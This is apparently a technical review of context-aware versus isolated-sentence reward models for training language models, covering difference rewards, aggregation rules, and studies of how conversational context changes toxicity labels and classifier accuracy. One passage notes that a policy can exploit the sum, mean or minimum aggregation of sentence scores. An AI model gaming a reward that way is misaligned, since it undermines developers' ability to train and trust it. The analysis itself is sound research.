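The graded isolated score removes about four harmless readings for every breach it removes, the same ratio as in the original passages. Making the penalty five times as strong would reduce breaches to 24, matching the context-aware reward, but would leave only 95 harmless readings. When the training objective above uses the correct penalties as the reward, no isolated score can do better than −0.2, and a score that reaches this limit achieves only 23% of the context-aware reward's improvement.

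The context-aware reward has another effect if the policy writes the sentence about ownership itself. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a step-by-step version of the formula, in which the value of a prefix replaces the reward:

value of a prefix = *β* · log(average of exp(final reward / *β*)),

where the average is over the ways in which the starting model might continue. The value of "The diary was her sister's" is about −0.28, because half of the continuations contain a breach. The value of "The diary was her own" is 0. The trained policy therefore makes the diary her sister's in only 12% of passages instead of 20%, and breaches fall to 15 per 1,000. So a context-aware reward also discourages situations in which a breach is likely, which may be unwelcome in a model that is meant to write fiction. A graded isolated score leaves the share at 20%, because it makes both openings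 equally costly.

These numbers are for a policy that can adjust each sentence's probability separately. A neural network can't do this, because the same parameters affect many sentences. Punishing "She secretly read her sister's diary" might also make "She read the diary" less likely after a prompt about the sister. Training on isolated scores could therefore work better than the table suggests, or worse if the network generalizes to the wrong cases.

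### Why a prefix-dependent reward is still an ordinary reward

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. A reward that scores "She read the diary" 0 in one passage and −1 in another still satisfies this assumption if the state is all the text so far.

Wu and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus every token already generated. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) use essentially the same definition. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. A passage about her own diary and one about her sister's are different states, so the same words can earn different rewards after each.

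Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the state as the context window, the text that the model can take as input. They point out that the latest token alone does not contain enough of the history. In a long passage, the owner's name may drop out of the policy's window but remain in the scorer's input. The policy then gets different rewards for identical inputs, and it can again learn only from the average.

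A scorer that uses later sentences to label an earlier one, like Wu and colleagues' factuality model, needs information that the state at the earlier sentence doesn't contain. But its scores depend only on the finished text, so the training algorithm can treat their sum as a reward for the final state.

### Difference rewards change the timing of credit

Difference rewards add up to the response-level reward, apart from a constant. In the sum

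(*F*₁ − *F*₀) + (*F*₂ − *F*₁) + … + (*F*ₙ − *F*ₙ₋₁) = *F*ₙ − *F*₀,

every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The remaining *F*₀ depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for every output that the policy might write. Difference rewards and the response-level reward rank those outputs identically, and the KL-penalized optimum is the same for both.

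In Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the response-level reward is 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The difference rewards add up to the toxicity of the empty text minus the toxicity of the finished text.

In the passage "She found a diary in the attic. She read the diary. The name on the first page was her sister's," the three sentences receive rewards of 0, −0.2 and −0.8, which total −1. If the name is her own, the rewards are 0, −0.2 and +0.2, which total 0. Both totals are right, but in the first version most of the penalty falls on the sentence about the name. A difference reward identifies the sentence that changed the score, which may not be the one that describes the breach.

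The telescoping sum is a case of a more general result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove that the best policy stays the same when the change in a potential from one state to the next is added to the existing reward. A potential is any function that assigns a number to each state. Difference rewards are an example if the existing reward is *F*ₙ at the end and the potential is the score of the text so far, reset to zero once the passage is over.

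The argument assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Some algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per sentence, the rewards of −0.2 and +0.2 no longer cancel, because −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.02, so she receives a small penalty for reading her own diary. Ng and colleagues' result allows discounting if the added term includes the same factor. The scorer must also stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy is training.

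Researchers can also spread a response-level reward over the text without scoring any prefixes. Chan and colleagues divide it among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much weight the model gave each token in its score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives each sentence a share of the reward, and the shares are never negative and add up to 1. Both methods can preserve the total, but if the passage scores −1, no sentence can earn a positive reward. Difference rewards can penalize one sentence and reward another in the same passage. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses them, scoring each segment of the output by how much it improves the match between the text so far and a reference solution.

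*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows with a two-token example that equal total rewards can produce different training updates. One token receives a credit of +1 and the other −1. The total is zero, yet the update makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, whereas a response-level reward of zero would change neither. Similarly, if the algorithm credited each sentence in the diary example only with its own reward, the policy would learn to avoid having her read her own diary and to write more sentences about names.

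Many algorithms avoid this by crediting a sentence with its own reward plus all later ones. The reading then gets −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. In general, sentence *i* gets *F*ₙ − *F*ᵢ₋₁, which is the response-level reward minus a number fixed before the policy wrote the sentence. Subtracting that number changes individual updates but not the average update. Difference rewards may therefore make training faster or steadier, but they don't change the ideal policy.

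### Sum, mean and minimum

To combine sentence scores into one score for a passage, a developer must choose an aggregation rule: the sum, the mean, or the minimum, which keeps only the worst score. These rules can rank the same two passages differently.

| Passage | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences, one breach | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 10 sentences, two breaches | −2 | −0.20 | −1 |

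The sum favours the shorter passage, while the mean favours the longer one because its harmless sentences dilute the two breaches. The minimum gives both passages the same reward, and once a passage contains a breach of the worst kind, further breaches don't lower its reward. A policy can exploit each of these properties.

None of the rules restores missing context. Reordering the sentences changes neither their isolated scores nor the sum, mean or minimum of those scores. The minimum also misses combinations that a threshold on the sum can catch. It can flag a passage that contains both "The diary was her sister's" and "She read the diary" only if at least one of the two sentences scores below the threshold by itself, and it would then also flag every harmless passage that contains that sentence.

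The reward model in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* uses a weighted sum of difference rewards. If every sentence has the same weight *w*, the total is

*w* · (*F*₁ − *F*₀) + … + *w* · (*F*ₙ − *F*ₙ₋₁) = *w* · (*F*ₙ − *F*₀).

The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its training loss uses only the difference between their totals. *F*₀ is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves only the scores of the complete responses. With equal weights, the nominally sentence-level model is therefore a response-level model. Taking the mean is almost the same, but *w* is then 1/*n*, so *F*₀ cancels exactly only when both responses have the same number of sentences.

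The paper avoids this by learning a separate weight for each sentence. With unequal weights, the intermediate scores no longer cancel. If the rewards of −0.2 and +0.2 have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the passage in which she reads her own diary gets −0.06 instead of 0. Learned weights change which passages get more reward, as well as when the reward arrives. The model computes each weight by comparing the text up to the end of that sentence with the complete response. A later sentence can therefore change how much an earlier one counts, and the final rewards can't be computed until the policy has finished writing.

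## How often context changes human judgments

The more often context changes a label, the more a classifier misses by scoring text in isolation. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having people label the same text with and without what came before it. Most such experiments are about toxicity in website comments. In two of them, context changed about 5% of the labels, which is considerable relative to the small number of comments that anyone found toxic.

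### Wikipedia comments

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers read only the comment. A separate group also read the discussion's title and the parent comment, which the writer was answering. The parent can change a comment's meaning. "Great argument!" sounds like praise, but in one exchange it is a sarcastic reply to someone who had just called another editor stupid. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the comment's label was the average of their judgments, rounded to toxic or not toxic.

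| | Toxic with the parent | Not toxic with the parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic alone | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The two groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic when the raters could read the parent and four stopped being toxic.

If the labels from people who also saw the parent comment are correct, the people who read the comments alone were 94.8% accurate. But they caught only 7 of the 16 toxic comments (44% recall), and 4 of the 11 comments they labeled toxic were false alarms. An isolated-sentence classifier that copied their labels perfectly would make the same errors.

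All these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% runs from about 3% to 9%, and for the recall from 23% to 67%. Some of the 13 changes must also come from differences between raters, since different people judged the two versions. In a related sample, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement at about 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If about 5% of comments are toxic, an alpha of 0.7 means that two people who read the same thing disagree on roughly 3% of comments. Two panels of three would disagree on fewer, perhaps 2%, or 5 of the 250. By that rough estimate, context explains about 8 of the 13 changes. The study could have measured this noise directly by having a third group also label the comments without context.

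It is also uncertain whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in the share of comments labeled toxic, from 4.4% without context to 6.4% with it. But if context were equally likely to change a label in either direction, 13 changes would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time.

A larger sample gives stronger evidence of a rise. Workers labelled 10,000 comments alone and 10,000 others with the parent comment and title. They marked 0.6% of the first set as toxic and 1.5% of the second. Random sampling can't plausibly explain a gap this large. However, the number of labels that context changed is unknown because the two sets contained different comments. The 0.9-point rise could come from 90 labels changing to toxic, or from 120 changing to toxic and 30 changing to non-toxic.

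The two samples also have very different toxicity rates, which is a reason for caution. Both consist of random Wikipedia comments of 10 to 400 characters, but people who read them without the parent comment called 4.4% toxic in the small sample and 0.6% in the large one. This sevenfold difference is much larger than the effect of context in either sample. The comments in the large sample were longer on average, at 161 characters against 100, and a different and much bigger pool of workers labelled them. At least one of these differences seems to affect the labels more than the parent comment does.

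### News comments

A year later, an overlapping team found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that people had already labelled without seeing the parent comment. They had five new raters label each comment with the parent in view, and compared the share of raters who called it toxic with and without the parent.

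That share was the same with and without context for 66.1% of the comments, lower with context for 24.3%, and higher with context for 9.6%. After conversion to yes-or-no labels, about 5.3% differed with context.

The ratings of some comments changed a lot. One reply accused another commenter of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the original raters called it toxic. None of the new raters did, since they could see that it answered a post accusing a group of foreigners of ruining their own country and coming to ruin the poster's. The share of raters who called "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 36.6% to 80% once they saw that it answered a similar jibe.

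The earlier Wikipedia study reports that toxicity rose with context in both of its samples, so Xenos and colleagues are wrong to describe the overall fall as consistent with it.

*"You" Is Not Toxic*, by Yue and Vance (2026), reanalyses the news comments. The original raters called 7.2% of these replies toxic, but the raters who saw the parent comment called only 1.2% toxic, so at least five out of six toxic labels disappeared. Without context, the original news raters seem to have erred mainly by calling non-toxic replies toxic, whereas the Wikipedia raters erred mainly by missing toxic comments.

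### Why the two studies disagree

| Comments | Toxic when read alone | Toxic when read with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 250 from Wikipedia | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 20,000 from Wikipedia, half in each condition | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| About 9,900 from news sites | 7.2% | 1.2% |

The difference between the Wikipedia and news results seems to come from the raters, or from the way researchers counted their votes, rather than from ruder comments under news articles. If news comments were ruder, the raters who saw the parent comment should have noticed this too, but they called 1.2% of them toxic, close to the 1.5% in the large Wikipedia sample. Raters who read the comments alone called 0.6% of the Wikipedia comments toxic, compared with 7.2% of the news comments.

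Different raters labeled the comments with and without context. In the Wikipedia study, both groups worked on the same crowdsourcing platform as part of one project. For the news comments, the labels without context came from a dataset published in 2019. Xenos and colleagues collected the labels with context for a paper published two years later, using workers with a record of high accuracy in seven English-speaking countries. Any difference in the instructions, the workers or the standards of the time would look like an effect of context.

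The number of raters also matters. Xenos and colleagues state that ten people originally labelled each comment, but Yue and Vance find that 66% of comments in the whole collection have four raters and some have many more. The "tattle tale" comment's score of 36.6% is also impossible with ten raters. Scores from four raters are multiples of 25% and scores from five are multiples of 20%, so the two can match only at 0% or 100%. If one of four original raters objected to a comment, its score had to change, whether or not the parent made any difference. The finding that a third of the scores changed is therefore weak evidence about the effect of context.

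A similar problem affects the yes-or-no labels. Yue and Vance call a comment toxic if at least half of its raters do, which takes two votes out of four but three out of five. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without the parent. Four raters would label it toxic 18% of the time, and five raters only 6% of the time. If the same rule produced both of their figures, part of the fall from 7.2% to 1.2% comes from the different number of raters. The choice of rule clearly has some effect, because a net fall of 6 points means at least 6% of the labels changed, and Xenos and colleagues counted only 5.3%.

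Even with ideal raters, whether context usually makes comments look more or less toxic would depend on how many look toxic when read alone. If only 0.6% do, context can lower that share by at most 0.6 percentage points, but it can raise it by far more. If many do, there are more comments that context could show to be harmless. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse, describes a 2021 experiment that fits this pattern. People labelled 8,000 tweets both alone and with all the preceding messages in the thread, and the share labelled abusive fell from 18% without context to 10% with it.

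So context can change labels in either direction, and neither direction is typical of text in general. Missed breaches may be the larger problem for a policy that writes gentle domestic stories, while false alarms may be the larger problem for one that writes about surgeons, soldiers and detectives.

### Why 5% is not an estimate for stories

Both samples were random, so they consisted mostly of comments that nobody would find toxic in any context. The share of context-sensitive text depends on what kinds of sentences a sample contains. Suppose context changes the label of 1% of bland sentences and 30% of sentences about risky acts. If one sentence in ten describes a risky act, context changes 3.9% of the labels. If half of them do, as in a crime story, it changes 15.5%. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that context may matter more for particular topics,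 for sarcasm, and in discussions of groups that are often abused online.

Raters also saw very little context, only one earlier comment and, on Wikipedia, a title. In a story, a character may serve peanut soup to a guest whose allergy was mentioned twenty pages earlier. Neither study could detect a label that depends on something so far back, because raters would lack that information in both conditions and give the same wrong label twice.

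Comments also include more of their own context than sentences do. The news comments averaged 56.5 words, often three or four sentences, and commenters wrote them for strangers who might not have read the whole thread. A novelist, by contrast, expects the reader to remember the previous page and can write "She read the diary" without repeating whose it is.

Finally, both studies were about toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. Readers can often recognize rudeness from the words themselves, but recognizing theft, betrayal or a broken promise depends more on facts such as who owns something or what someone agreed to.

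The last three differences suggest that stories contain more context-sensitive sentences than comments do, but they don't give a number. To get one for a particular policy, researchers would have to run the same kind of experiment on that policy's output.

### Contexts written to change the verdict

Other researchers choose the context themselves, so their results show how much context can change people's judgments, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

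*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 requests that a language model might refuse with two contexts, one meant to make answering safe and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is judged by the setting and the people involved. About 21 people judged each of the 900 pairs of request and context. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the safe contexts for a later benchmark, gives the example of a request for help with impersonating a public figure on social media. The request looks like preparation for fraud, but the person asking may be taking a marketing course.

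Context had a significant effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). Chance is unlikely to explain this, but with so many judgments even a modest shift could produce a p-value that small, so it does not measure how much the judgments changed. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues report no significant shift in three of the benchmark's 45 categories, and say that people considered requests related to crimes against children unsafe in any context. Some norms therefore need little context, at least in the situations the researchers wrote.

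These people were deciding whether a model should answer a request, not whether a sentence describes a breach of a norm. The two judgments can differ, since a murder scene can describe a terrible breach and still be safe to write.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. The language model GPT-4o wrote a comment to go before each statement and another to go after it, in a harmful and a benign version. After removing poor-quality contexts, the researchers had 4,302 statements with context and 2,520 without. On balance, context moved the labels towards toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and away from toxic for the other five groups.

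Yet the toxic share was 40.0% both with and without context, so a comparison of totals, like the one for the 20,000 Wikipedia comments, would have found no effect. Such a comparison could also miss a difference in a training experiment. A context-aware classifier may flag as many sentences as an isolated-sentence classifier but flag different ones, so the two would push the policy towards different text.

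Half of the people who judged each statement belonged to the group it was about. They disagreed with the other half on 27.5% of the statements. Context reduced that disagreement for statements about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. More information does not necessarily bring people closer to a single correct label, because they can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was offensive.

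When a model writes the text, the missing information may be about the reader. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) tested advice on money and health from three commercial models. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the answers for highly vulnerable users 5 out of 7 for safety, while evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers 3. Earlier text from the model would not have revealed the problem unless the user had mentioned those circumstances.

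### Getting people to read the context

Labels with context are hard to collect because many raters don't read the context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues first tried showing workers all the earlier comments in the discussion, and found that the workers tended to ignore them completely. When workers ignore the context, comparing their labels with labels collected without context makes context seem less important than it is.

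The researchers responded by cutting the context to the parent and the title, and by asking workers whether the parent was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic compared with the reply. Workers can't answer that properly without reading the parent, but the question may also affect how they label the reply. Someone who has just decided that the parent was vicious may find the reply mild by comparison, or may start looking for hostility in it. The group without context could not answer this question, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the context and the question.

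Xenos and colleagues also used only one earlier post as context. They explain that when context is longer or subtler, it is harder to be sure that anyone has taken it into account. This problem is worse for a story, because a rater who judges one sentence on page 20 needs to read 19 pages first. If the same rater judged every sentence in order, that reading would yield many labels, but a careless rater would make all of them unreliable.

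If the same person labels a comment both with and without context, the first answer may influence the second. Pavlopoulos and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups, but the platform could then offer only 19 workers with context and 23 without. Each worker with context had to judge about 39 of the 250 comments on average, so one unusually strict person could change several labels. The work was also slow. When the researchers dropped the requirement for separate groups, they got 196 and 286 workers. This is why their larger sample has different comments in its two halves, which prevents a direct comparison.

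Suvarna and colleagues collected the labels in two phases, showing people the statements alone first so that the context could not influence their first judgment. They recruited 828 people, but agreement was modest, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. Some later datasets rely on a few people who can spend longer labeling. *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers toxicity in conversations across six languages, used three university staff members or students for each language.

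Small panels make it difficult to tell a context-sensitive sentence from a disputed one. Suppose that 70% of people would call a sentence a breach after reading the whole story. The majority of a random panel of three would give the opposite label 22% of the time, compared with about 3% for a panel of 21, the size used for *CASE-Bench*. But having 21 people label every sentence of a long story would cost seven times as much as having three, and each would have to read the story.

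## Whether classifiers become more accurate when they read the context

People label some comments differently when they read what came before, so a classifier that also reads this context should make fewer mistakes. The first direct test found no reliable gain in accuracy. Later studies found gains, but some may come from better pretraining, or from clues in the context that have little to do with whether the judged text breaks a norm.

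### Adding the parent comment

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on their 20,000 Wikipedia comments, some with the parent comment as input and some without. They tested all of them against labels from people who had read the parent. They added the parent in three ways:

- A second network converts the parent into a list of numbers. The classifier combines this list with a similar one for the comment.
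- BERT takes the parent and the comment as a single text with a marker between them, and trains on such pairs.
- A classifier that has already trained on single comments receives the joined text only when it is tested.

The next table gives the ROC AUC for the first two methods. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes text in both directions.

| Classifier | Trained on labels from people who saw only the comment | Trained on labels from people who also saw the parent |
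|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, comment alone | 56.48% | 56.38% |
| BiLSTM, second network for the parent | 56.13% | 58.00% |
| BERT, comment alone | 75.94% | 73.49% |
| BERT, second network for the parent | 74.60% | 74.46% |
| BERT, joined text | 73.29% | 73.54% |

The classifier with the best score was trained and tested without parent comments. But each score is an average over five random splits of the data, with a standard error of 1.3 to 3.9 points, so the differences within each type of classifier could easily be due to chance.

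The third method, joining the texts, looked more promising. It raised Perspective's score from 79.27% to 81.89%, and that of a version of BERT trained on 100,000 news comments from 78.08% to 81.69%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01, so a small real gain is still possible.

These classifiers were trained only on single comments, so they treated the joined parent and reply as one long comment, and a rude parent would raise its score. If rude comments tend to attract rude replies, this alone would improve the ranking of the replies, so even a real gain would not show that the classifiers used the parent to interpret the reply.

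### How a real gain can disappear

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute their result to the small number of context-sensitive comments, 5.2% in their sample of 250. An average over all comments can hide a large improvement on so few. Suppose that an isolated-sentence classifier labels 95% of ordinary comments correctly but only 40% of context-sensitive ones. Its accuracy is

0.948 × 95% + 0.052 × 40% = 92.1%.

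If reading the parent raises the 40% accuracy to 60%, overall accuracy rises to only 93.2%. If the longer input also lowers accuracy on ordinary comments from 95% to 93.9%, the gain disappears.

This arithmetic works for accuracy, but the experiment measured ROC AUC, which compares toxic comments with harmless ones. What matters there is the share of toxic comments that depend on context, and in the small sample 9 of the 16 toxic comments seemed toxic only with the parent. Suppose an isolated-sentence classifier ranks those nine no better than chance, and ranks each of the other seven above a random harmless comment 95% of the time. Its ROC AUC is

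(9 × 50% + 7 × 95%) / 16 = 69.7%.

Raising the nine from 50% to 80% would increase the total to 86.6%. Some of the nine probably reflect disagreement between raters, but even half that improvement would have been easy to see.

So the classifiers probably never learned to use the parent comment, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues also suggest, because the training data had so few toxic examples. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic. Three-fifths of these, about 90, were used for training, and perhaps half of those depended on the parent comment. Each test set had only about 30 toxic comments, which explains the large standard errors.

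Xenos and colleagues tested whether context helps a classifier on comments that people rate differently after seeing the parent comment. They ran Perspective on their 10,000 news comments, with and without the parent added, and measured how far its score was from the share of raters who called the comment toxic after seeing the parent. Adding the parent made no visible difference over all the comments. It clearly reduced the error only when they limited the comparison to comments for which seeing the parent had changed the share of raters by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 40% to 20%.

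This may not be a gain in understanding either. When context changed a comment's human score, it lowered the score 72% of the time. Anything that lowers Perspective's scores would therefore reduce its error on most of these comments, and adding a polite parent to a rude reply might lower them by diluting the rude words. Adding an unrelated polite comment instead would test this. Xenos and colleagues tried artificial parents, but report only that the error still grew with context sensitivity, not whether real parents gave a lower error.

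They also trained a version of BERT to predict how much context would change a comment's score. It reached a ROC AUC of 80.46% from the comment alone, and simply joining the parent comment to its input did not help. Even without seeing the parent comment, a reader can tell that a reply such as "NO!!" is incomplete. When the researchers used the model to pick 250 comments from two million, they found more context-sensitive comments than in a random 250. Such a model could help build the larger training sets that the Wikipedia experiment lacked.

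Errors in the human labels also make gains harder to detect. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined 1,070 tweets, about 12% of the collection, whose labels had changed when people saw the earlier messages. One of the researchers read them all and judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases, that one of the two labels was a mistake in 31%, and that the tweet was unclear with or without context in 14%. If that is right, only about 6.6% of the collection was context-sensitive, and a perfect classifier that reads the context could beat a perfect one that doesn't by no more than that.

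### Replies that offend by agreeing

A reply whose own words are harmless can still be offensive because of what it responds to. If someone insults an ethnic group and a chatbot answers "I know, right?", the chatbot has endorsed the insult. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied such replies using ToxiChat, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads, each extended with replies from two language models, GPT-3 and DialoGPT. DialoGPT is a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Five crowd workers labelled each thread, marking which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with the ones before it.

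Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered but only 13% of the safe ones, perhaps because people who disagree with an offensive comment tend to ignore it. The language models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. This removed most of the profanity, which appeared in only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies, but the model still wrote 179 offensive replies to the 2,000 threads.

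Baheti and colleagues trained several classifiers to detect offensive comments. One was a BERT model that received each comment alone. Another was built on DialoGPT and received the whole thread up to and including the comment.

| Classifier | F1 on first posts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, comment alone | 0.598 | 0.610 |
| DialoGPT, thread so far | 0.737 | 0.674 |
| DialoGPT, thread so far, with extra training data | 0.741 | 0.704 |

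The thread model did better, and the paper links this to its access to the full thread. That access can't explain its lead of 0.139 on first posts. Nothing comes before a first post, and DialoGPT processes text from left to right, so later replies can't affect how it classifies the post. The paper suggests that pretraining on Reddit helped on first posts. On replies, where context could help, the lead was only 0.064.

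Pretraining may therefore explain all of the improvement on replies. Context may still have helped, because Reddit pretraining may be less useful for replies, some of which came from chatbots and made little sense. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving the DialoGPT classifier each reply without its thread.

The best classifier was also less reliable on generated text, which a reward model has to score. Its F1 was 0.673 on GPT-3's replies and 0.489 on DialoGPT's, perhaps partly because DialoGPT's offensive replies were rarer and seldom contained swear words.

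Baheti and colleagues then used their classifiers to select training data. They labelled replies from five million Reddit threads and kept those with the highest-confidence labels. They trained one copy of DialoGPT on replies labelled safe, and another on replies labelled both safe and neutral, meaning that the replies did not agree with the previous comment. This is ordinary training on filtered text rather than reinforcement learning, but the classifiers' labels still determine what the model learns to write. They tested both copies and Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained on polite conversations, on threads that ended with an offensive comment.

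| Model | Offensive, by classifier | Agrees, by classifier | Offensive, by people | Agrees, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| DialoGPT, safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% |

Training on safe replies nearly halved the number of offensive replies but increased agreement with offensive comments. The increase is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, with 500 replies per model, runs from about 0 to 9 percentage points, and because the classifier that measured agreement made many mistakes. Human ratings show the same pattern, though. Of the four models that people rated, Blender was the least offensive and agreed with offensive comments the most.

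The likely reason is that most safe replies answer safe comments, where agreeing is harmless. A model trained on them learns to agree, even with vile comments. The classifier that selected the replies had read the thread, so giving a classifier the context did not prevent this. Selecting for neutral replies as well reduced agreement by 35% according to the classifier and by 19% according to people. The 19% drop is a difference of 10 replies out of 250 and could be due to chance.

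### Community rules and conversation history

In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues collected about 20,000 Reddit comments that moderators had removed for breaking a stated rule and 32,000 that moderators had left up in the same discussions. They sorted the rules into nine types, including harassment, spam, trolling and wrong format. For each type, they trained classifiers on four kinds of input: the comment alone, the comment with the conversation history, the comment with the name of the community, and all three.

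Giving the classifier the name of the community improved detection of every type of violation. Adding the conversation history helped with format and content rules, made little difference for incivility and harassment, and tended to hurt on rare types such as trolling. The researchers suspect that the extra network needed to process the history had too few examples of the rare types to learn from. Their best classifier reached an average F1 of 78.64%, which they describe as a nearly 50% improvement over baselines without context. The 50% figure overstates the effect of context, because the baselines they list include Perspective, which was never meant to detect spam or bad formatting.

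The community name's contribution is also less clear than it seems. The name helped most with harassment, where it corrected 154 false positives, but 106 of those comments broke a rule about incivility. In one, a user told another to get over it and called him a stupid idiot. The community, which discusses the game *World of Warcraft*, has no separate rule against harassment, so its moderators removed the comment as uncivil. The classifier had learned which rule the moderators would cite. A reward that penalizes every breach equally would gain nothing from this, because the comment would be a breach under either rule.

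Two years later, Moon, Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Twitch, where viewers post messages during a live video (*Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, 2023). Context should matter more there, because 70% of the messages have fewer than four words. Annotators who read only the message could not identify the broken rule in 33% of cases, but this fell to 9% when they also read up to two minutes of the preceding chat.

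The researchers trained one classifier to separate messages that moderators had acted on from messages they had left alone, and others to recognize particular types of violation. The table gives F1 scores for some of these classifiers with different kinds of context.

| Context given with the message | Any violation | Harassment | Incivility | Discrimination | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
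| Same user's messages in the last two minutes | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Five messages just before the moderator acted | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Five messages just before the judged message | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| First five messages of the two-minute window | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Context helped in every case with detecting a violation, but not always with identifying its type. Moon and colleagues explain that harassment often depends on how messages relate to each other, while discrimination and privacy violations are usually evident from one message. This is plausible, but the evidence about discrimination and privacy is weak. The whole dataset has only 105 cases of discrimination and 16 of privacy violations, and the test set contains a tenth of the messages, so it has about ten cases of discrimination and one or two of privacy violations.

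The 0.95 in the last row is suspiciously high. The streams averaged about 316 messages a minute, so on a typical stream the first five messages of the window span about one second, and other viewers posted them almost two minutes before the moderator acted. They seem unlikely to help so much in predicting whether a later message breaks a rule. Moon and colleagues suggest that the real offence often came much earlier than the message they labelled. Another possibility is that the contexts of moderated and unmoderated messages differed in some way that the classifier could detect without judging the message. Giving a classifier only the context would have tested this. If it still scored well, the gain would have little to do with judging messages in context.

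More context did not always help. The classifier performed best with 15 to 20 messages from before the one being classified. When the context was instead taken from just before the moderator acted, adding messages made the classifier worse. Many of those messages would have appeared after the offending one, so they were mostly noise.

Classifiers that read Twitch messages in isolation also struggled for reasons other than missing context. Moon and colleagues tested four existing tools on 1,051 messages that annotators had recognized as harassment or discrimination from the message alone, and on as many harmless ones. The tools caught between 11% and 55% of the offensive messages, and Perspective caught 39%. (The paper labels these figures as precision, but they must be recall, because as precision they would imply more false alarms than there were harmless messages.) Slang, abbreviations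 and typing errors probably account for many of the failures, since the annotators had not needed context.

On Reddit, by contrast, a classifier that read only the comment separated removed comments from the rest with an F1 of 0.99, so context could hardly improve the result. Moderators' decisions are unlikely to be that predictable from the text, so the removed comments may differ from the others in some superficial way. If they do, this dataset can't be used to measure how much context matters for deciding whether a comment breaks a norm.

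### Keeping track of who replied to whom

Most of these classifiers turn the context into one long text or one list of numbers. Anuchitanukul and colleagues argue that this loses the structure of a conversation, and *Graphically Speaking* tests the idea on about 25,000 Reddit comments. Two trained annotators labelled each comment after reading the preceding thread, and experts settled disagreements. The context was marked as critical to the label for about a third of the abusive comments.

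The paper's own classifier represents a thread as a network in which each comment is linked to the one it answers. BERT first converts every comment into a list of numbers. Each later layer updates every comment's list with a mixture of its neighbours' lists, using learned weights. After three layers, a comment's list can include information from comments up to three replies away. To limit the size of the network, the researchers kept only the original post, the most popular replies and the chain of replies leading to the judged comment, typically 9 comments and at most 25.

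| Classifier | F1 | Correct when context was critical | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 74.53% | 70.71% | 81.67% |
| Joined text | 74.17% | 70.80% | 82.33% |
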